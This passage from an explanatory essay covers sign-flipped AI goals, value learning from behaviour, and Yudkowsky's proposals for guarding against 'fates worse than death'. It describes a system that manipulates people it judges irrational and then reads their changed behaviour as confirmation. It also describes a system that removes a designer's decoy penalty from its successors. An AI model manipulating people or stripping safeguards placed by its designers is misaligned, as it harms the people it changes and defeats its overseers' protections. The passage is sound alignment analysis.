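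Most of that benefit comes from learning the sign. Suppose the agent could find out whether v is right but could never distinguish u from −u. If v is right, which has a 30% chance, the agent gets 1. Otherwise it raises u and expects 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. Its expectation is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, only slightly better than 0.3. Learning the sign as well would add another 0.6.

Waiting therefore fails when the available evidence can't reveal the sign. If the agent learns only by watching people, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it could wait forever without changing the ratio of its credences in the two readings. It needs either a different kind of evidence, such as how a person's reasoning works, or a normative assumption for interpreting the behaviour it sees.

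Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that can influence people can expect to gain by overriding the behaviour of anyone it considers less than fully rational, if only to make them pursue the inferred reward function more efficiently. A system with the right sign will help the woman get better at staying dry, but one with the wrong sign will try to stop her from carrying umbrellas. Once the system has changed her, her behaviour will seem to confirm that it was right.

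### Goals that are safer to reverse

All these treatments concern how much influence −u should have over the agent's choice. None of them would have helped in 2019, when a bug reversed a goal that nobody doubted. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) suggests protecting against such errors by choosing a different goal. It defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death", an outcome worse than an AI system quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A system with an exact description of human values is a small error away from one that pursues their opposite. An extortionist could also use the description to work out which threats would be most effective.

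He first considers a decoy, a term the designers could add to the system's utility function to make some trivial event the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. If an error flipped the function's sign, the system would fill the universe with these pieces of paper and would have no particular reason to torture anyone. This helps only if the error flips the decoy along with the rest of the function.

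Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail anyway. The system would realise that the only reason anyone would produce such paper is that its own utility function penalises it. The easiest way to prevent the paper would be to remove the decoy from any successor it builds. The designers could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, but they would have to weight it carefully, or the system would spend all its effort on preventing that event.

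He prefers not to give an early system a full description of human values. Its designers would have it carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects that its operators hadn't approved. The system would not represent the difference between death and anything worse, so if its goal were reversed, it might still kill everyone but wouldn't be pointed towards the worst outcomes.

The case for the limited goal depends on how likely a sign error is and how much value the limited goal gives up. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a fate worse than death −100, and the limited goal achieves 0.9 if all goes well. Suppose also that a sign error would lead a system with the full goal to bring about the fate worse than death, and a system with the limited goal to cause extinction. The limited goal is then better whenever the chance of a sign error is more than about one in a thousand.

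One commenter in the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* puts the chance that a sign-flipped system would produce the worst outcome near zero. The commenter argues that this would happen only if the system's description of human values was correct and everything else about it worked. Otherwise, it would probably just use people as raw material. Another commenter replies that a small language model met these conditions in 2019. This is a fair reply, since the ratings and training worked and only the sign was wrong. But one bug in a small model is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a system that people had tested much more carefully.

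Two readers who commented on the essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, raise other difficulties. One points out that a system which can't tell extinction from something worse won't favor either if it ever has to choose between them. It also wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The same limitation would make the system poorly suited to negative utilitarianism, which is largely about such differences. Choosing a limited goal is therefore not neutral between value hypotheses.

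The other reader doubts that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they dread, because people express both through comparisons. Yudkowsky proposes having people give death and everything worse the same label, "bad", so that their examples don't reveal which outcomes are worst. He concedes that a simple error might still lead such a system to the full set of human values, and so to their opposite.
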